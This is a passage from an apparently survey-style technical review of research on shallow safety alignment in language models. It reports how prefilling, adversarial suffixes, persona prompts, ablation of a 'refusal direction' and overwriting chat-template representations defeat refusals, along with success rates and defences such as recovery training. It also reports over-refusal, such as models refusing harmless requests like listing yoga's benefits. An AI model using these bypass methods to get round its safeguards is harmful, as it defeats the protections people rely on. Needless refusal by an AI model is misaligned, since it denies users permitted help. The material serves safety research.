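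But the argument is weaker when a token's probability is 0.5 than when it is nearly 1. At 0.5, a token still has half the maximum effect on training, and a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens. With ε at 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound rules out nothing. The average may combine near-certain tokens with much less certain ones, in which case the argument would hold for many positions but not all. The argument gives a good reason to expect training to concentrate on the opening, but it doesn't explain how strong the concentration is.

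In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute this dependence to token position. They argue that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction. They treat a token as a sign of incomplete training if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most such tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words. Penalising them at every step cut the success rate of a four-token prefill on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. This shows only that pushing the model away from its base version restores refusals, not that position caused the problem, because the penalty would work whatever had made the two versions alike.

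The two accounts differ on how hard it should be to teach a model to refuse late in an answer. It should be hard if late position weakens the training signal, but easy if predictability weakens it, because a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is very unexpected and so produces a large gradient.

### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues trained a model on late refusals of exactly this kind. A safety recovery example consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The text is incoherent, since it breaks off in the middle of helping, but it gives the model practice at a situation that ordinary training leaves out. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with harmless requests and the model's own original answers to them, so that it would stay helpful. They minimised

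0.2 × [−log P(r | x, h₁ … h_k)] + 0.8 × [−log P(y′ | x′)]

where r is the refusal and x′ and y′ are a harmless request and its answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
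| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The small number of examples needed fits Lyu and colleagues' account better than an account based on position alone. Helpfulness declined only slightly. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, the share of answers the judge preferred fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

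Suffix attacks lost much less of their success than prefilling did. Attackers usually search for a suffix that makes a compliant opening likely, so a model that can recover from such an opening should be harder to attack. But a suffix remains in the context for the whole answer and, unlike a few prefilled words, may keep affecting the model after the opening.

Recovery training also has limits against longer prefills. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, used a deliberately misaligned model to write harmful answers thousands of tokens long, and prefilled up to 2,500 tokens of them. After 500 tokens, ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. A version with recovery training refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, so it still failed to refuse roughly half of the requests. The researchers looked for stock refusal phrases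 in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a refusal that came later or used unusual wording.

Lyu and colleagues object that depth is not the whole problem. They let an answer begin as a normal refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point, and had the model continue from there. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, even though the first few words were safe. Consistency could explain this result if it is the underlying mechanism, because the model would continue whatever the latest text had started.

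They then compared further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat on plain refusals, on recovery examples, and on refusals interrupted by a harmful passage. For the interrupted refusals, they tried each passage in 32 positions and trained on the one where the model most strongly favoured continuing the harmful content.

| Further training | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens |
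|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Interrupted refusals | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Recovery training also helps considerably against insertion, cutting the success rate at 25 tokens from 76.6% to 18.4%. But prefills of the same length succeed only 3.8% of the time after this training. Recovery examples always put the harmful text at the start of the answer, and the model may have partly learned to treat that position as a cue, much as BERT learned a new rule about passive sentences from its added training data.

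Training on interrupted refusals solves most of the insertion problem, but depth still matters. Both this method and training on recovery examples used harmful passages of 50 tokens, and attacks with a 100-token prefill succeeded about 21% of the time against each. On Gemma-2-9B, training on interrupted refusals did worse against prefilling than training on recovery examples at every length. It cut the success of suffix attacks on Llama-2 from 34.5% to 2.5%, but Lyu and colleagues did not run that test on the recovery-trained model, so it is unclear which method works better against suffix attacks.

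### Whether the model still recognises the harm

A model that keeps helping with a harmful request after a prefilled opening may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so but fail to act on that information. Two studies have used probes to test this and reached opposite conclusions.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, trained a probe on Llama-2-7B-Chat to separate 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones. The probe was more than 98% accurate when applied at the end of the request, but little better than chance when applied after a compliant opening to the response. They conclude that the style of the opening overwrites the model's internal signal of harm.

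Zhang and colleagues recovered the signal by inserting, partway through an answer, the chat-template tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A simple classifier that read the network's activity at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy in every model family they tried. Reading the activity at the latest word of the answer instead gave clearly worse results.

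The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Zhou and colleagues trained their probe at one position and applied it at others, so it could fail even if the information was still there in a different form. In both studies, the latest word of the answer was a poor place to look for this information. The inserted tokens can attend to the whole conversation, including the harmful text, so the model may be working out the harm afresh at those tokens instead of carrying the signal forward.

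Zhang and colleagues also tested behaviour by inserting the template tokens and letting the model continue, and it often refused. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill, but more than 95% of the time with the inserted tokens, even after 500 tokens of prefill. The model evidently still had the information it needed to refuse, so shallow alignment looks mainly like a failure to act on that information. However, the method works less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model they tested.

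Zhou and colleagues' fix worked well against prefilling, even if their diagnosis is doubtful. They started the model's responses with a compliant opening and used reinforcement learning to penalise it more as harmful content built up. The success rate of prefilling on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 27.1% to zero. Other attacks still succeeded on up to 25.5% of requests, so a model that learns to recover from a compliant opening can still be vulnerable to attacks through the prompt.

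### Fifty open-weight models

Most of this evidence comes from small models, several of them old. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers, including the largest Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi models then available. They tried 115 prefills with each of 179 clearly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful only if two guard models both rated the answer as substantial help.

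When an attack counted as successful if any of the 115 prefilled attempts worked, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every recent model. The exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, at 75%. So many attempts can produce a high rate through repetition alone, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of these requests, so prefilling explains only part of its result. Most of the other large models resisted repetition much better. With five attempts using the single most effective type of prefill, the success rate was about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking and ranged from 74% to over 90% for the other large recent models.

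Attack success rates were similar at all model sizes within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss families, and in one line of Qwen3 reasoning models the larger ones were more vulnerable. The training explanation would predict this, since larger models are no worse at continuing a text consistently. Struppek and colleagues suggest that training data and alignment methods matter more than size.

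Reasoning before answering helped some models but did not remove the problem. Many wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted this as a successful attack because the material could still be read. Attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 25% of requests when the prefill went into its reasoning, but on at least 99% when they bypassed it. Bypassing the reasoning also lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost every type of prefill.

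Six large recent models show signs of progress. A general agreement to help, the standard example of a prefill, worked on only 19.6% of requests on average. These models seem to depend on more than their opening words, although other prefills still work. The test was limited to requests that needed little reasoning, and the researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct. They read a sample of the guard models' verdicts and found a few errors in both directions, but not enough to change the overall pattern.

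### Who can write the opening

Prefilling requires control of the model's answer, which a prompt alone does not give. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has that control, but blocking prefilling would still leave them other ways to remove refusals, such as editing the weights. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling on three models with versions whose weights had been edited to stop refusals. The edited versions gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of the requests, about the same as the unedited models did with all the prefills available.

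The company that hosts a model decides whether users can prefill its responses. Anthropic's developer guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to set an output format or keep a fictional character consistent. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the release notes of a toolkit for building AI agents. Removing the feature protects a hosted model from prefilling attacks even if its alignment is shallow.

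A user who can only send messages needs another way to make a compliant opening likely, such as an adversarial suffix. If the service lets users change the sampling settings, they can also sample answers until one doesn't open with a refusal. Qi and colleagues' figures for varied sampling settings, 54.9% and 84.3% before recovery training, show that shallow alignment can matter even when the user writes no part of the answer.

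Defenses against adversarial prompts don't reliably stop prefilling attacks. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method designed to defend against attacks through the prompt. Across five models, the method lowered the average success rate of prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama3-8B the rate stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%. The paper suggests that some models may need training aimed specifically at prefilling.

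### Keeping the decision early

If the first few tokens matter so much, a developer could leave the decision there and protect it. Qi and colleagues tried this against harmful fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they multiplied the gradient at each token position t by

w_t = 2σ(β_t × [log P_original − log P_new])

where σ is the same function as in Rana's curve for forbidden words, and the two probabilities are those that the original model and the model in training give to the next token in the data. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes that token more likely than it was originally. The constant β_t controls how fast it shrinks. The researchers set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token's probability has tripled, its weight is 0.2 at the third position but still about 0.95 at the tenth.

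After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with this constraint, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model could still learn harmless tasks, such as summarising conversations, almost as well as without the constraint. A company that sells fine-tuning can impose such a constraint on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

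In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further and made the early decision explicit. Before each reply, their model writes a line assessing what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a label to comply or refuse. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when the label on its final turn is correct. The training conversations are built from requests already known to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule can check the label without a judge model.

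The method targets attackers who spread a harmful request over several messages, so that by the last message a compliant opening to the reply seems natural. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training with the rule raised the average share of safe answers across five sets of such conversations from 59.9% to 90.4%. On the hardest set, which human attackers wrote, the share rose from 38.0% to 58.5%. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so the results don't measure how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts to its replies.

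Ma and colleagues report increases in over-refusal that are hard to call modest, though they describe the cost in helpfulness that way. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the model's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4%. On XSB, a similar set, it rose from 30.0% to 54.4%, and Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 15.6% to 56.8%.

The label largely controls the reply. When the researchers forced the label to "refuse", even models that had only been told to use the format, without further training, gave safe replies every time. When they forced it to "comply", those models became much less safe, while the trained ones mostly stayed safe. So training had changed the replies as well as the labels.

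The researchers also forced a refusal label and then prefilled part of a harmful reply after it. A few prefilled tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model's protection declined gradually as the prefill grew, while the trained Qwen3 model kept only a small advantage over its untrained version. Ma and colleagues accept this limit because their defence assumes an attacker who controls only the user's messages.

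Recovery training is meant to stop attackers who can write part of the answer, and it seems to cause less over-refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused 12.8% of XSTest requests, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary version. Ma and colleagues did not include recovery training in their comparison, so their results don't show how well it would handle an attack spread over several messages. The explicit label suits a hosted service that doesn't accept prefilled answers, and it gives the operator a decision to inspect. For a model that anyone can download, recovery training addresses the more immediate problem. A model could also be trained to do both, writing its decision first and returning to a refusal when harmful text follows.

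## One internal direction that switches refusal on and off

Ma and colleagues trained a model to write its decision to comply or refuse as a visible label. Many ordinary chat models have a similar signal internally. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the signal was a single direction in the residual stream. Deleting it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

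### Finding the direction

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens between the request and the answer. At each layer and token position, they took the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

This produced one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests with little effect on the model's other behaviour.

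A residual stream with only two dimensions is enough to show what deleting the direction does. Suppose that harmful requests average (5, 5) and harmless ones average (2, 1). The difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the same direction with length 1 is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The amount of r̂ in the harmful average is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the amount in the harmless average is 2. Ablation subtracts those amounts:

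(5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The two averages now coincide. Individual requests keep any differences at right angles to r̂, so a harmful request at (6, 4) moves to (1.92, −1.44) and can still be told apart from the rest. Adding r does the opposite of what an attacker would want, because it moves the harmless average from (2, 1) to (5, 5), where the harmful average was.

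A real model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and ablation removes only one of them. Arditi and colleagues removed this direction at every layer and every token position so that no later layer could write it back. When they added the direction instead, they did so at only one layer.

### What the interventions did

Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

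To compare ablation with other attacks, the researchers built the same deletion into the models' weights and tested six of the models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed | Direction and system prompt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
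| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama-2 results weaken the claim that refusal depends entirely on one direction. With its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety instructions, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the requests even after the deletion. Further tests suggested that the system prompt's content did not fully explain the difference between the two model families.

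The deletion did little damage to other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on school mathematics problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, however, fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

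Wang et al. (2025) extended the result in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, finding that a direction extracted in one language also works in the other languages in which the model has learned to refuse. By November 2026, researchers were using the method routinely. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, describes extracting the direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checking it by adding and removing it.

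### Harm and refusal as separate signals

These experiments are strong evidence that refusal depends on this one direction, but they don't show how the model recognizes harm, because deleting the direction would stop refusals whether its input came from a sound judgement of harm or from a crude detector of particular words.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this and said they used the name "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does.

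In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying models' mistakes. They collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. For each request, they checked whether the model's activation was closer to its average for harmful requests it correctly refused or for harmless requests it correctly answered.

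The result depended on the token position. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the other harmful ones, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the last template token, just before the answer, requests grouped by whether the model refused them. The first position therefore seems to carry a signal of harm and the second a signal of refusal. The researchers did not find the same grouping by harm at neighbouring positions.

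The difference between averages at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between them in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so checking only whether the model refuses can't show that the two do different things.

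To tell the two directions apart, the researchers designed a task in which the affirmative answer means that a request is harmful. They described a user's request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. For a request to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

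A reader commenting on an online summary of the paper, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work more shallowly than its name suggests, by promoting words with a negative or declining sense. This weakens part of their argument, because if the direction promotes the word "No", then a "No" about the cake doesn't show that the model's judgement of the cake stayed the same. But the two directions have opposite effects on the same answer, which is good evidence that they are different signals.

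The over-refusals are the best evidence of a shortcut. When a model refused a harmless request, its harm signal usually marked the request as harmless, so something else must have helped trigger the refusal. Zhao and colleagues' results don't show what that was, but a sensitive word is an obvious candidate.

The harm signal may itself rely on shortcuts. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an online essay, warns that a direction can pick up wording or sentence structure. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which probably differ in style and subject as well as harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does.

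### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal intact

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, a jailbreak could suppress the refusal signal without weakening the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues tested this with adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewording and prompt templates. The refusal signal fell for jailbreak prompts overall, but the harm signal stayed strong for some of them. Qwen2 still internally represented most successful persuasion prompts as harmful, so it had the information needed to refuse them. A classifier using that signal labelled 75% of these prompts harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model.

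Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on its harm signal. Training can therefore make a model comply with requests that its harm signal still marks as harmful. Prompts can have a similar effect, as when prefilled models continued harmful answers that they could still classify as harmful.

### Jailbreaks that suppress it

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached a different conclusion from tests of seven chat models, 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average change in a model's activity at the end of a request when the jailbreak is added. In the four models easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Most of the vectors also pointed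 away from a harmfulness direction, except in MPT 7B.

The researchers then reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting a vector as the model answered. A vector from one type of jailbreak usually stopped the other types too. To measure how much of this effect came from restoring the harm signal, they repeated the test after deleting the harmfulness direction from each vector. The table gives the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked.

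| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector without harm component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.3% | 2.5% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.2% | 14.1% | 35.4% |

Disturbing the network in any direction stops some jailbreaks, so the random vector serves as a baseline. Deleting the harm component removed between 40% and 73% of the vectors' advantage over this baseline in six of the models, but only 3% in MPT 7B. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing the harm signal is a central mechanism in most of the models, though not the only one.

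The study found no clear relation between how far a jailbreak lowered the harm signal and how often it worked. Rewriting requests as poems lowered the signal more than most other methods, but succeeded only 32.7% of the time on Vicuna 13B. One role-play prompt lowered the signal much less on Qwen1.5 14B but succeeded about 96% of the time.

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues agree with Ball and colleagues. Across five models and seven methods, their probes tended to classify successful jailbreak prompts as safe. But when the researchers translated the probes' main direction into vocabulary, it corresponded to words of agreement and refusal, such as "Sure" and "Sorry". The probes may therefore have been detecting something closer to Zhao and colleagues' refusal signal than to a judgement of harm.

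### How far the findings conflict

The two teams used "suppressed" in different senses. Ball and colleagues measured how far the harm signal fell compared with the same request without a jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues checked whether the activation was closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. Suppose the signal is 10 for a plain harmful request and 7 with a jailbreak, and the boundary between harmful and harmless requests is at 5. Ball and colleagues would count the signal as suppressed because it fell by 3, while Zhao and colleagues would count it as intact because it is still on the harmful side.

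Token position may also matter. Because the tags at the end of an instruction carry information about refusal, Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over every token in the request. They reached similar conclusions, but the harmfulness signal fell less in every model except MPT 7B. Their first measurement may have included some of the refusal signal, although averaging over many tokens could also have weakened a real harm signal. Their harmfulness direction was better controlled than usual in one respect, because they built it from harmful requests and harmless rewrites that kept most of the words and the sentence structure.

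Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the directions for harm and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and separated between layers 20 and 28. Ball and colleagues took their jailbreak vectors from the middle layer of each network, where the two signals may still have been mixed.

Chua and colleagues read the signals at layer 27 instead and found that three attacks had different effects. A prompt that gave the model an unrestricted persona suppressed only the refusal signal. An attack that repeatedly reworded the request suppressed only the harm signal. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. The persona attack fits Zhao and colleagues' account, and the code attack fits Ball and colleagues'.

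The rewording attack succeeded while the refusal signal was on, which is hard to explain if refusal depends on one switch. The switch may operate before layer 27, where the signal was measured, or that measurement may not capture what decides the model's answer.

Chua and colleagues also averaged the activity over the first 32 tokens of the answers. The harm signal returned strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attack. A model can therefore fail to detect harm in a request but detect it in its own answer after it has started writing.

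*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that jailbreaks work in different ways. The researchers collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and trained probes to predict from a model's activity on the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were accurate on attempts like those in their training data, but how well they worked on other attacks depended on the family of attack. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks rely on distinct mechanisms. They also changed the models' behaviour by intervening on the features the probes had found, and non-linear probes gave larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. A single direction would therefore miss part of what makes a jailbreak succeed.

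This result and Ball and colleagues' finding that one vector stops many types of jailbreak can both be true, because the tests measure different things. If every refusal has to pass through the same bottleneck, pushing the model towards refusal there should stop most jailbreaks, however each one had prevented the refusal. The vector's success is therefore only weak evidence that the jailbreaks work in the same way. Predicting which attempts will succeed is harder, since it requires knowing how they differ from those that fail. Ball and colleagues' results suggest that the fall in the harm signal doesn't predict this well, so a probe would have to use other features, which may differ between methods.

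Some disagreement may also come from the choice of models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models and measured how often each one failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models built from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models shared pretraining data but had different random seeds, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed.

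Of 91 attack templates, the most effective one stayed the same in only 27% of comparisons between models with different pretraining seeds. These models had at most a billion parameters, so larger ones might vary less. Still, a study of one released model can't show whether a jailbreak will leave the harm signal intact in another model, even one with the same training recipe.

### Several directions or one decision

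Finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by optimisation instead of taking the difference between averages. They looked for directions that make refusal steadily more likely when added in larger amounts and, when removed, make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

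Removing an optimised direction lowered TruthfulQA scores less than removing the direction computed from averages. Removing the averaged direction cut Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised one cut it to 56.7. Across seven models, the loss was 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions, so some of it probably came from unrelated information in the averaged direction.

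The researchers also found whole regions of directions with both properties, which they call refusal cones. A cone contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where b₁ to b_N are directions at right angles to one another. They found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective, but larger Qwen2.5 models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

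A model can have a refusal cone even if it has only one way of deciding to refuse. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two numbers exceeds 5, and that harmful requests are at (3, 3) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Setting either number to 0 for a harmful request leaves a sum of 3, so the model complies. Adding 6 to either number for a harmless request makes the model refuse. Any positive mixture of these two directions also works, so the model has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though its decision depends only on the sum.

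Changing one direction can affect another at right angles to it through later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues used a stricter test of independence. Two directions count as independent if deleting either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the model's activity unchanged at every layer. Optimising for this condition, they found several directions whose removal led to harmful answers much more often than removing a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as they removed more of these directions together, and removing four or more worked better than removing the averaged direction.

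This is good evidence that several separate signals contribute to refusal. But a model could still add those signals and make one decision from the sum, as the toy model does with its two numbers. The researchers also optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the averaged direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may limit how distinct the directions can be. A prompt alone can suppress at least one of the independent directions, since adversarial suffixes that the researchers optimised to suppress it succeeded 36% of the time.

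In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the 2024 result holds for refusals unrelated to safety. Models may also decline when a question is incomplete, when they lack an ability, or when the user treats them as a person with a body. The researchers extracted directions for 11 categories of refusal from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

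Even so, adding any of the directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused, and over-refusal rose along with correct refusals. The style of the refusal varied, and could be a statement of policy, a request for missing information or a vague deflection. The similarity may be partly due to the strength of the intervention, because the researchers chose strengths that made models refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, which left little room for differences. But they saw broadly the same trade-off between correct refusals and over-refusal at weaker strengths.

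Removing directions revealed more of a difference. Without the safety direction, the models made few safety refusals, but they still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. The single-direction account therefore fits fairly well for the refusals that Arditi and colleagues studied, but not for every reason a model might decline. When Joad and colleagues instead removed a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories, refusals fell broadly across the categories.

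The direction can also show that a modified model has become less safe. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the activity of modified Llama, Gemma and Qwen models matched the refusal direction of the official version. They converted the match into a score, using other modified models whose behaviour they had already tested. Across 18 new models, the score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer. But a weaker match did not always mean a less safe model. One modified Gemma model matched the direction less well than the official version but gave harmful answers to only 7.6% of requests, against 23.0% for the official one.

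## Adversarial suffixes and the chat template

Arditi and colleagues took their refusal directions from the model's internal states at the template tokens between the request and the answer. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal state at the last of these tokens reflects whether the model will refuse. The tokens themselves carry no information about the request, because they are the same in every conversation. The Llama 3 chat models have five: a marker that ends the user's message, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a blank line. The model computes the first word of its answer from its internal state at the blank line.

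The chat template tokens that follow the user's message are the first fixed tokens that can attend to the whole request, which makes them a convenient place for the network to store a summary of it. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that chat models rely too heavily on this summary when deciding whether to refuse, a problem they call template-anchored safety alignment.

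### Where the model reads the request

Leong and colleagues studied six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens. For every attention head, they measured how much attention the final position paid to the request and to the template tokens after it:

attention shift = (average attention to a region on harmful requests) − (average attention to it on harmless requests)

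In all six models, the largest shifts were towards the template and away from the request. One head in Llama-3-8B attended mainly to "tea" when the request was about types of green tea, but mainly to "assistant" when it was about evading plagiarism detection.

The two shifts are nearly the same observation, since a head's attention weights add up to 1 and any attention the request loses must go to other tokens. A head can also attend to a token without taking much information from it, so the researchers tested whether the model used information from the template.

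They first needed a quick measure of whether the model was about to comply. Subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues did, gave them a scale in the final layer that separated harmless from harmful requests with 98.7% accuracy. They then ran a harmful request and replaced what the final position read from one region with what it would have read there in the matched harmless request. The effect is the share of the gap that the replacement closes:

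effect = (score after patching − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

Patching what a few important heads read from the template closed much of the gap. Patching what they read from the request did little, and in most models the difference remained large as the researchers patched more heads. The final position therefore gets most of its evidence from the summary in the template rather than directly from the words of the request.

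This is good evidence of a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the summary is bad. The bottleneck is a weakness because an attacker who can corrupt the summary doesn't need to change the request.

### Overwriting the summary

Leong and colleagues corrupted it directly. While a model answered a harmful request, they replaced the information that some of its heads read at the template tokens with information from a harmless request, leaving the prompt unchanged. On harmful requests from HarmBench, the models then complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreaks, or more often: AIM, a handwritten persona prompt; PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request; and AmpleGCG, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes.

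The intervention was especially effective on the two Llama 3 models, which resisted the ordinary attacks better. Leong and colleagues suggest that these models' apparently stronger safety may depend more on a shortcut. The result could also just reflect how much control the experimenters had. But the altered models still wrote about the requested subject, so the template evidently determined whether they complied and not what they wrote about.

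Ordinary jailbreaks affect the same tokens. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers measured a harm signal at every layer and template position. When an attack failed, the signal at the last few template tokens started low, rose sharply in the middle layers and ended close to its level for a plain harmful request. When an attack succeeded, the signal rose only modestly.

This agrees with Ball and colleagues' finding that effective jailbreaks weaken the harm signal. But the measurement is ambiguous in the same way as theirs, because activity at these tokens may reflect refusal instead of harm.

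### Checking again during the answer

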